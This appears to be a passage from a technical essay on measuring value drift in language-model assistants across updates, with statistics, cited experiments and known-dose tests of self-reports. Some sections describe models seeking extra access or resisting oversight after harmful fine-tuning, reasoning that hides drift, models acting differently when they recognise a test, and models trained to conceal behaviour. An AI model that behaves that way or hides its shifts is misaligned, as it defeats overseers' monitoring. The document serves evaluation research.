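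Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, and gives a formula for the number of questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / δ².

Here δ is the average shift, ω² is the variance of the true shift from one question to the next, and K is the number of answers each model gives per question. σ²_A and σ²_B are the average variances of a single answer from models A and B. If the tester draws dilemmas at random from a large set like the 16 combinations, the numbers needed are:

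| Answers per dilemma from each version | Dilemmas needed if comparing overall averages | Dilemmas needed if comparing item by item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 350 |
| 10 | 180 | 38 |

Pairing matters most when the assistant answers each dilemma many times, because repetition reduces the effect of randomness in the answers but not the differences between dilemmas. The results for each dilemma also show where the change occurred.

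### False alarms from testing many values or contexts

At the 5% level, an unchanged assistant triggers a false alarm in one test in 20. The risk of at least one false alarm grows quickly if the tester examines many values or contexts:

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms | Choices per version for each test, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
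| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 400 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 | 600 |
| 16 (one per value) | 56% | 0.8 | 740 |
| 80 (16 values in 5 contexts) | 98% | 4 | 930 |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

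The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the results a tester flags, so it suits a first screening of many contexts if a second test will follow. A software library described in *evalci* (2026) applies either method to every comparison the tester ran, including those they choose not to report.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether new versions of three judge models were harsher than the old ones. A new version of Gemma appeared harsher (p ≈ 0.045), but the difference was no longer significant after they corrected for eleven tests. It also shrank from 0.30 to 0.11 standard deviations on a broader set of items.

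### How large a shift could have gone unseen

A test that finds no significant difference may have had too few answers to detect one. An equivalence bound shows how large a shift the test could have missed. It is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the shift. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the tester runs two separate checks at the 5% level, one that the shift isn't too far up and one that it isn't too far down.

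Suppose each version makes 400 choices at equal stakes of 1, and the results show no difference. The 90% interval runs from −5.6 to +5.6 percentage points, so the weight on feelings could have risen by about 0.24, more than half the rise in the running example. If the measured difference were −3 points, the bound on the size of the difference would be 8.6 points.

A tester needs about 1,600 choices per version to have an 80% chance of establishing that any shift is within 5 points, assuming the assistant hasn't changed. Choosing the acceptable range beforehand prevents the tester from picking one just wide enough to include the result. Kaplan fixed a range of ±0.3 on the seven-point scale before comparing the compressed models.

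### Testing the method on deliberately induced drift

In the preprint *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) applied these methods to two small open models whose behaviour he had changed on purpose. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no reasoning phase.

Each question stem was designed to reveal one disposition, such as whether the model would seek more access than its task needed. There were 30 stems on self-interest and 30 on accepting human oversight, and another model wrote six paraphrases of each. There were also 35 harmful requests, which were not paraphrased. The model that wrote the paraphrases also classified every reply as aligned or not. A reply counted as aligned if it declined the extra access, accepted oversight or refused the harmful request.

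Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Because training can change behaviour even when its content is harmless, Kaplan compared these models with a version trained only on correct answers to the same questions. Training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off.

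Every version answered every question twice. Across 40 null tests on self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and two of the 95% intervals excluded zero, as expected by chance. The models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the noise in the main self-interest comparisons, and the classifier for 2% to 16%. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than improving the classifier. The design effect ranged from 0.9 to 3.0.

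The smallest self-interest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points with it off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. Qwen's figure is smaller with reasoning on partly because of the percentage scale. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer about 97% of the time after training on correct advice, and answers vary little so close to the maximum. The two Qwen settings are closer on the logistic scale, where a fall of 3.2 points from that level is a shift of about 0.7, and a fall of 8 points from Qwen's 88% with reasoning off is a shift of about 0.6.

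An overall score can hide a shift. An early run used 47 stems to compare Qwen trained on harmful advice with Qwen trained on correct advice across seven dimensions. The overall share of aligned answers fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval of −8.2 to +2.4. Yet self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline.

Kaplan then wrote new stems for these two dimensions. In the new test, self-interest fell 12 points, a smaller drop than before but still clear. Results chosen because they were large often shrink when retested. A tester who screens many values and finds one that moved should likewise confirm the shift with new dilemmas.

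### Reasoning can hide a shift

The main experiments produced very different results depending on whether Qwen reasoned before answering. The table shows the change in self-interest, with negative numbers meaning fewer aligned answers than after training on correct advice alone:

| Share of harmful advice in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
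| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When 75% of the advice was harmful, the same trained model shifted by 1.2 points with reasoning on and 30.4 with it off. The 1.2-point shift was not distinguishable from zero, and the equivalence bound was 2.9. That bound applies only to Qwen with reasoning on. Kaplan calculated the bounds after the experiments, so they are weaker evidence than bounds fixed in advance.

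A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate run with the same 75% model, the fall was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points after at most 256 tokens of it. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the shift, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Kaplan suggests three possible explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also give Qwen's original safety training more influence. Or the shift may be hard to see because reasoning brings nearly all the answers close to 100% aligned.

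The logistic scale allows a rough check of the last explanation. With reasoning off, the fall from 88% to 57% is a shift of about 1.7 on that scale. The same shift starting from 97% would lower the share of aligned answers by about 12 points, which the test would easily have detected. The 100% limit could therefore explain much of the gap between 30.4 and 1.2 points, but not all of it.

A tester should measure a reasoning assistant with reasoning on and with it off. If users always receive answers with reasoning on, the results from that setting describe what they will experience. The results with reasoning off may reveal a change that would appear if someone later shortened the reasoning to save money.

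These experiments don't show how often ordinary updates cause drift, or whether reasoning hides it as well in larger models. Most levels of harmful advice had only one training run. Kaplan measured the share of aligned answers, not trade-off weights, so the results don't show whether reasoning would hide a rise in the weight a model gives to feelings.

### Option order and answer words

An update can change how strongly an assistant favours an option because of its position. Suppose the weights stay at 2.0 and 1.5, but the assistant develops a lean of 0.4 towards the second option. If the candid reply always comes first, its share falls from 62% to 52%, as in the real update. If it always comes second, its share rises to 71%. A change in this lean therefore moves the share in opposite directions in the two orders, while a heavier weight on feelings lowers it in both.

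In yes-or-no questions, the assistant may favour a particular word as well as a position, so reversing the options isn't enough. Huang separated these effects in an experiment with ten recent models and 20 moral dilemmas, asking either whether the model approved of an action or whether it opposed it, and printing either "yes" or "no" first. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible lean, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning leaned towards "no" by 0.70 and towards the option printed last by 0.21.

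GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning barely leaned towards either word. But when the options had neutral labels such as A and B, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whether that meant approving or opposing. This lean fell to about 0.12 when Huang worded the opposing question differently, so it may have depended on the wording.

These leans were largest when a model was close to undecided, so the near-even dilemmas that are most useful for measuring the weights are also the most prone to false signals. One check is to ask each question in every form and see whether the shift appears every time. Another is to let the assistant answer in its own words and have a second model record which option it chose. In Huang's experiment, two models agreed on 99.3% of such answers.

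### Wording, settings and lost answers

A shift that appears in only one paraphrase probably comes from its wording. A tester can accidentally change the wording between versions if the new version comes with a new system prompt. To check for this, testers can use identical text for both versions and compare the shift across paraphrases. People's moral judgements also change with wording and order, and Wasson and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether language models are more sensitive to these changes than people are.

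Changing the temperature can hide a shift or exaggerate it. At temperature 0, the assistant would give only its usual answer, so a fall in candid answers from 62% to 52% would not show up, and a fall from 55% to 43% would look like a complete reversal. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Testers should keep it fixed and collect more answers, or read the answer probabilities directly if the model provides them and answers without reasoning.

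Hardware can also affect the results. Kaplan found that results from the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, and the comparisons with reasoning turned on used different servers. To check for this, a tester can run both versions side by side and include the old version in every session.

Missing answers can also look like a shift. Before training, Qwen almost never used up its token limit without answering. After training on correct advice, it did so at least once on 30% of the questions. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again, which may have hidden part of the drift. In Huang's experiment, a strict program for reading answers rejected 2,400 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost all because of a full stop inside bold formatting. The program could read between 44% and 78% of that model's answers, depending on the form of the question. The tester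 should therefore count missing and unreadable answers separately for each version and type of item.

### A changed judge

If the assistant writes free-form feedback, a judge model may have to score it for candor. Replacing the judge between the two measurements can shift the scores even if the assistant hasn't changed. In Kaplan's earlier study, a second judge's scores averaged 0.36 points lower, more than the 0.3 points Kaplan had chosen as the smallest difference of interest.

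*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that all five version updates it examined changed how strictly the judge scored essays, but the newer versions weren't consistently harsher or more lenient. Zhang and Yang found that a new version of Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. A new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of research proposals the same score, so it could hardly distinguish good ones from bad.

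The simplest check is to keep the old answers and have the same judge score them again alongside the new ones. If the scores of the old answers have changed, the judge or its instructions must have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) replaces the judge with a smaller model in one case and gives it a harsher scoring prompt in the other, to test methods for telling whether the judge or the system has drifted.

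When a developer withdraws the old judge, the tester can check its replacement on reference answers that the old judge has already scored. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 judge calls for this check. If every score has moved by a similar amount, the tester can correct for the difference. If the order of the answers has changed, the tester needs to score everything again with the new judge. If the new judge gives most of the answers the same score, the tester shouldn't use it.

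Using the same judge throughout removes a constant bias, but the measured shift can still be the wrong size. Kaplan's classifier detected only 77% of known harmful medical answers and never marked a correct one as harmful. If those rates stayed the same, a 10-point rise in harmful answers would appear as a 7.7-point rise.

### A model that recognises a test

An assistant may choose differently when it recognises a test. An update that makes the assistant better at recognising tests can therefore look like a shift in its priorities, and a real shift can be missed if it appears only in ordinary conversations. A null test cannot detect either problem, because the assistant can recognise the test equally well in both samples.

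*Value Leakage* (2026) provides evidence that a model's recognition of a test can affect the results. In an experiment on how models' own values bias their answers, the researchers added a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation. The models mentioned being tested more often, and the measured bias fell sharply. The researchers infer that hidden awareness of the test probably did not cause the original bias, because the note would then have made no difference.

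A tester can add a similar note to half the dilemmas for both versions of the assistant. If the note changes the choices, recognising the test affects them, and the tester should compare the two versions separately with and without the note. If the note makes no difference, the assistant may have already recognised the test without it, or its choices may not depend on recognition.

Kaplan looked for signs of this problem in two ways. First, two judge models rated how much each question looked like a test. The average was 6 out of 7, but the self-interest questions that looked most like tests did not show larger or smaller shifts than the rest. Second, he counted how often Qwen mentioned being tested in its reasoning. The rate was highest, at 75%, when the prompt contained 100 examples of harmful advice, and Qwen showed no detectable drift in that condition. These findings make test recognition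 a less likely explanation for his results, though he had no questions from real users to compare with.

Realistic dilemmas make it harder for a model to recognise a test, and conversations from actual use provide a better comparison. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes measuring whether models can distinguish records of evaluations from records of deployment. It notes that some tasks may reveal that they are tests, because developers don't yet use models for such high-stakes work. A test is easier to hide in an ordinary request, such as one for feedback on a short story. But an assistant that recognised every test and concealed a shift would still pass all these checks.

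## Testing whether self-reports register a shift of known size

Once a tester can measure a shift in an assistant's choices, they can test whether its self-reports register that shift. In a known-dose test, the tester trains shifts of several sizes into copies of the assistant, measures each shift from the copy's choices, and asks each copy about its values. Plotting the change in the reports against the measured shift shows how closely the two match.

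### Training in the shifts

For the running example, the tester could aim for five versions. The weight on candour stays at 2.0 and counts for 100:

| Intended shift in the weight on feelings | Weight on feelings | Candid answers at equal stakes of 1 | Choices per version needed to confirm the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.5 | 62% | – |
| 5 points | 1.6 | 60% | 6,600 |
| 10 points | 1.7 | 57% | 1,600 |
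| 20 points | 1.9 | 52% | 400 |
| 40 points | 2.3 | 43% | 100 |

To make each version, the tester writes several thousand dilemmas with varied stakes. A program samples an answer to each one from the probabilities that the logistic model gives for the intended weight. The tester then fine-tunes a copy of the assistant on those answers. The training text must not mention values or weights, because the copy could then repeat that text when asked about its values.

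The copy with a shift of 0 gets the same training, on answers generated from the original weights, to show what the training does apart from the shift. Even harmless training can change a model, as it did in Kaplan's experiments.

Training may not produce the intended shift in a copy. For example, the answers from the models that Liu and colleagues trained were more lopsided than the training data. The tester therefore measures how each copy weighs its values in new dilemmas. Each size of shift also needs several training runs, because Atkinson and colleagues found that updates with nearly the same effect on choices can have very different effects on self-reports.

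Blending models may produce shifts of more sizes without further training. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) average the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of two models fine-tuned from the same original. They rely on earlier findings that such a blend behaves somewhere between the two. A tester could blend the 40-point copy with the 0-point copy in different proportions, but would still have to measure each blend, because an equal mix may not have half the shift.

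The tester then collects self-reports in every format: open descriptions, verbal scales, numbers with stated ranges, comparisons between two descriptions, and choices from an array of policies. Using several wordings helps if they all measure the same quantity, but similar prompts can easily measure different ones. *Value Leakage*, for example, uses one 0–100 rating prompt for how much the model would like the user to do an activity and another for how much the model itself would enjoy it.

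### Slope, scatter and flat stretches

The slope of the plot is how much the report changes for each one-point change in the weight. A slope of 1 means the reports move as far as the weights, a slope of 0.5 means they move half as far, and a slope of 0 means the format doesn't register the shift. If the slope is known and steady, a tester can correct for it, for example by doubling the reported change when the slope is 0.5.

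Scatter is how far the points lie from the line. Some of it comes from variation between conversations, which averaging the answers reduces. The rest comes from differences between training runs, which asking the same copy more often doesn't reduce.

A flat stretch near zero means that reports stay the same until the shift reaches a certain size. These invented results show why the tester needs to look at the whole plot:

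| Measured change in the weight | Reports move half as far | Reports miss small shifts | Reports respond only to being trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 8 |

A straight line fitted to the reports that miss small shifts has a slope of 0.8 and a correlation of .97. These figures look better than a slope of 0.5, but the reports are useless for shifts of 10 points or less. The last column shows why the 0-point copy is worth including. A tester who trained only a 20-point copy would see a rise of 8 points and might mistake it for an imperfect report of the shift.

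Rounding or coarse verbal labels can cause a flat stretch, unless the answers vary enough for averaging to reveal the shift. For example, if an assistant rounded to the nearest ten but its unrounded answers varied by about 6 points, a 5-point rise would raise its average by almost exactly 5 points. If the average stays flat even though the answers vary enough, the flat stretch needs another explanation. For instance, the assistant's choices may have changed without affecting whatever it uses to describe itself.

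### An invented example of the smallest detectable shift

All the numbers in this example are invented. An assistant reports the weight on feelings on a scale from 0 to 100, and its answers vary with a standard deviation of 6 points when the tester repeats the question. The tester takes ten reports from each version. The typical error in the difference between the two averages is

6 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 2.7 points.

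For 80% power, the average reported change has to be about 2.8 times this error, or 7.5 points. If the slope is 0.5, the weight itself must shift by about 15 points:

| Real shift | Average change in the reports | Chance of detecting it with ten reports per version | Reports per version for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 15% | 90 |
| 10 | 5 | 46% | 23 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 80% | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 96% | 6 |

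On these figures, the assistant's reports would very probably reveal the 20-point shift in the running example. If the slope were 0.25, the smallest shift the tester could detect with 80% power would be 30 points, and the tester would usually miss the 20-point shift.

This calculation assumes that training changes the reports only by changing the weight. Suppose reports from different 0-point copies also move up or down by about 4 points for reasons unrelated to the weight on feelings. The typical error in a reported change is then √(2.7² + 4²), or 4.8 points, and the smallest detectable shift rises from 15 points to 27. Taking 100 reports from each version instead of ten lowers the smallest detectable shift only to about 23 points.

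Even with this extra scatter, three training runs at each of the five sizes would let the tester estimate the slope with a typical error of about 0.08, which is small enough to tell a slope of 0.5 from 0 or 1.

### Error in the measured weights

Noise in the reports adds scatter but doesn't change the slope on average. Error in the measured weights flattens it, because it spreads the points out sideways without moving the reports to match. On average, the tester finds

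measured slope = true slope × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the real shifts and E is the variance of the error in measuring them. The five shifts from 0 to 40 points have a variance of 200. If each copy's measured weight has a typical error of 7 points, E is 49, and a true slope of 0.5 appears as 0.40. With an error of 14 points, it appears as 0.25. A tester could then blame the assistant's self-knowledge for a fault in the choice test.

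Only errors that differ between copies have this effect. An error in the original version's weight moves every point sideways by the same distance, so it doesn't change the slope.

More choices reduce the error. Because the tester assigned the shifts, they can also average the measured weights and the reports over all the copies with the same intended shift, so that the errors tend to cancel. If the average measured weight is 16 points higher in the 20-point copies than in the 0-point copies, and the average report is 8 points higher, the slope is 8/16, or 0.5. Averaging over only a few copies leaves some of the flattening.

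### Controls for what the reports are about

Self-reports may change with the shift without describing the assistant's own weight on feelings, so the tester also asks every copy about AI assistants in general. If a 20-point shift raises the number a copy gives for itself by 10 and the number it gives for a typical assistant by 8, most of the change is in its general idea of assistants or in how it uses the scale.

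Including an unchanged model in every session shows whether the test itself has changed. A separate model can read samples of each copy's feedback to writers and estimate the weight from them. If its estimates follow the shift as closely as the assistant's self-reports do, asking the assistant about itself adds nothing.

The most revealing control may be to shift a value that the questions don't cover. The tester trains some copies to give more weight to brevity, then asks them only about candour and feelings, which the training left alone. If the reported weight on feelings still rises, their self-reports may register that something has changed but not what.

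Models can make this kind of mistake. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated an experiment in which researchers inject a concept into a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

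Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection anyway. When the models could also answer that the text had been manipulated, neither reliably distinguished manipulated text from an injection.

Numerical ratings can be just as unspecific. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were, from 0 to 9. They also trained probes to estimate each state from a model's activations. Pushing the activations from the low end of a state towards the high end raised the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the ratings did respond to a change inside the model. But a rating was linked most strongly to the probe for its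 own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

Asking the question also changed the state, typically by about three standard deviations on the probe, and asking about the length of the last reply changed it by the same amount. These were temporary states in small and medium-sized models, and a trade-off weight may be more stable. Still, a rating that changes with a model's internal state does not necessarily measure what the question asks about.

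A flat plot is also ambiguous. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked which one. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, no better than chance. By the end of base training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. An assistant's activations may likewise contain information about a shift that doesn't reach its answers.

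Singh and colleagues argue that introspection must meet two conditions. The report must depend on something inside the model that can't be recovered from the prompt, and the model must represent its own internal state, not merely respond to it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could be accurate without representing its own state. The known-dose test meets the first condition because every copy gets the same questions. It can't show that the model meets the second, but a tester who only wants a working measurement doesn't need it to.

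By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, though success on one task doesn't readily carry over to others. A model whose self-reports have a good slope for candour and feelings may therefore not have one for another pair of values.

### The nearest existing evidence

No published study appears to have trained models to shift their values by several different amounts and then asked them to report each shift. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models can report broad tendencies they acquired through fine-tuning. Those tendencies reflect large shifts, so the finding is little evidence that models can report a 20-point change in one weight.

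Kaplan used graded doses of harmful advice, but measured the model's answers, not its self-descriptions. He rules out asking the model about drift because the parameters that may have changed also produce its description of itself. That is a good reason to test a report before trusting it. But the reports that Plunkett and colleagues collected became more accurate after training, so an experiment can settle whether a report registers a shift.

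Kaplan's experiment also shows why a known-dose test needs to collect choices and reports in the same setting. Readings of Qwen's internal state moved steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, even though reasoning kept most of the shift out of its answers. If a tester measured choices with reasoning on and collected reports with it off, the choices could show little of the shift, and accurate reports of it could look like false alarms.

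*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* comes closer to self-reports, but in the opposite direction, because the researchers trained the models' value ratings and then checked behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 6, they set every rating for one target value to 1 and left the other values at the model's usual ratings. The target value's rating fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points as a result, about half the length of the scale. A control model had the same training with no ratings changed.

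To test behaviour, the researchers used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled the value at stake in each post and the verdicts that people who cared more or less about it would give. The score is positive if the model's probabilities moved towards the verdict of someone who cared less:

| Value trained down | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
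| Achievement | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Security | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Benevolence | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Power | −0.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| **Average over seven values** | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

Ratings fell by similar amounts in all three models, but the average effect on verdicts was more than three times as large in Qwen as in Falcon. For conformity, the ratings fell and the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Wording seems to be part of the reason, since most of the conformity statements were about following rules or holding back. When the researchers rewrote them as active choices, the scores turned positive in all three models.

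The models also played a text game that rewards points and achievements. Training them to rate achievement lower reduced the game score of all three, while training them to rate power lower had mixed effects. Both tests show that a large change in a self-report can accompany a large, small or even reversed change in behavior. They can't show whether a change in behavior would alter a self-report. The study also used only 1 and 6 as target ratings, so it didn't vary the size of the shift.

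The choice of behaviour also affects how well a report seems to match. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 entities and compared them with what the models did in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Correlation with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | .94 to .98 |
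| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | .80 to .91 |
| Refusing less often to give donation advice about preferred entities | .57 to .83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when a right answer earned the entity a donation | Positive in two models (.55 and .64), negative in one (−.24), no clear link in two |
| Succeeding at longer tasks that required the model to act as an agent | No detectable link |

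The correlations are strongest in the task most like the preference question, since both ask the model to pick one of two entities. The donation advice prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. However, *Value Leakage* found that the recipient of a donation did affect how long models persisted in an agentic task, so the lack of a link in long tasks may not hold generally.

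A known-dose test needs to confirm the shift on more than one kind of behaviour. If an assistant chooses the gentle reply more often when given two options but writes the same feedback as before, its report that its priorities haven't changed may be right about the feedback. Slama and colleagues compared entities within unchanged models, so their correlations don't show whether a stated preference would change after an update.

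### Training better reporters

If untrained reports have a low slope, a tester could try to teach the assistant to report better, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), training just one added vector improved detection of injected concepts by 75% and introspection by 55% on concepts outside the training set, without increasing false alarms. This suggests that models may have some ability to report on themselves that they don't normally use.

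Boëlle and colleagues use a method from Goel and colleagues, in which an add-on module describes what fine-tuning has changed in a model. The researchers start with many copies of one model, each fine-tuned on a different task, and attach the same small module to every copy. They train only the module, so that the combined model correctly answers "What task have you been finetuned on?". They can then attach the module to a copy that wasn't used in training.

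With the original method, the module soon memorised its training copies and became less reliable when a test copy had a different kind of fine-tuning. Boëlle and colleagues therefore added blends of two copies to the training set, with a combined description as the right answer. On 90 new copies fine-tuned on language tasks, this raised the average accuracy grade from about 3.9 to 4.2 out of 5 when the training copies had the smallest kind of fine-tuning, and from about 4.6 to 4.8 when they had the largest. The test was fairly easy, because the module had already seen descriptions of all 90 tasks. On models trained to conceal their behaviour, blending raised the rate at which the module revealed that behaviour by 4.7 percentage points.

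The module names a task or behaviour, and Boëlle and colleagues didn't train it to give the size of a change. A tester could train such a module on copies of the assistant with known shifts, using the size of each shift as the right answer, and then test it on new sizes and new values. This would require access to the assistant's parameters. Success would show that a trained module can recover the shift from a changed copy, but not that the assistant could have reported it unaided.

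Another problem is that training the assistant to describe its own conduct can change that conduct. Blandfort and Pawar found this when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. They used each model's answers in 151 categories of questions to measure how much more often it affirmed a behaviour when the affirming answer was "yes" than when it was "no". The models then learned to predict how often they would answer "yes" to questions like a given set of examples.

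Every model's predictions improved on 40 categories held out of training. The correlation between predicted and measured gaps rose from .76 to about .95 for Gemma and from −.17 to about .7 for DeepSeek. But the measured gaps also changed, by an average of 0.05 for Gemma and 0.27 for Llama. The correlations of Llama's new predictions with its old and new behaviour differed by about 0.2, and Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama was partly describing its old behaviour.

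Some of the apparent improvement in self-knowledge came from the models becoming more typical. On demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. Predictions of Gemma's behaviour from other models' average behaviour also improved, by 0.12, without using Gemma's self-reports, which leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma.

Training on one kind of self-report also did little to improve another. In a separate experiment, models were trained on 30,000 examples to predict features of their next answer to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on new categories rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its self-reports about general tendencies rose only from .18 to .19. A tester who wants reports of trade-off weights probably has to train the assistant on those weights directly.

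The order of training therefore matters in a known-dose test. If the tester trains in a 20-point shift and then teaches the copy to report, the lessons may move the weight again. A safer order is to teach reporting first, measure the resulting assistant's weights, and only then train in the shifts. The tester can then see whether the reports follow changes made after the lessons, as they must to be useful for monitoring later updates.
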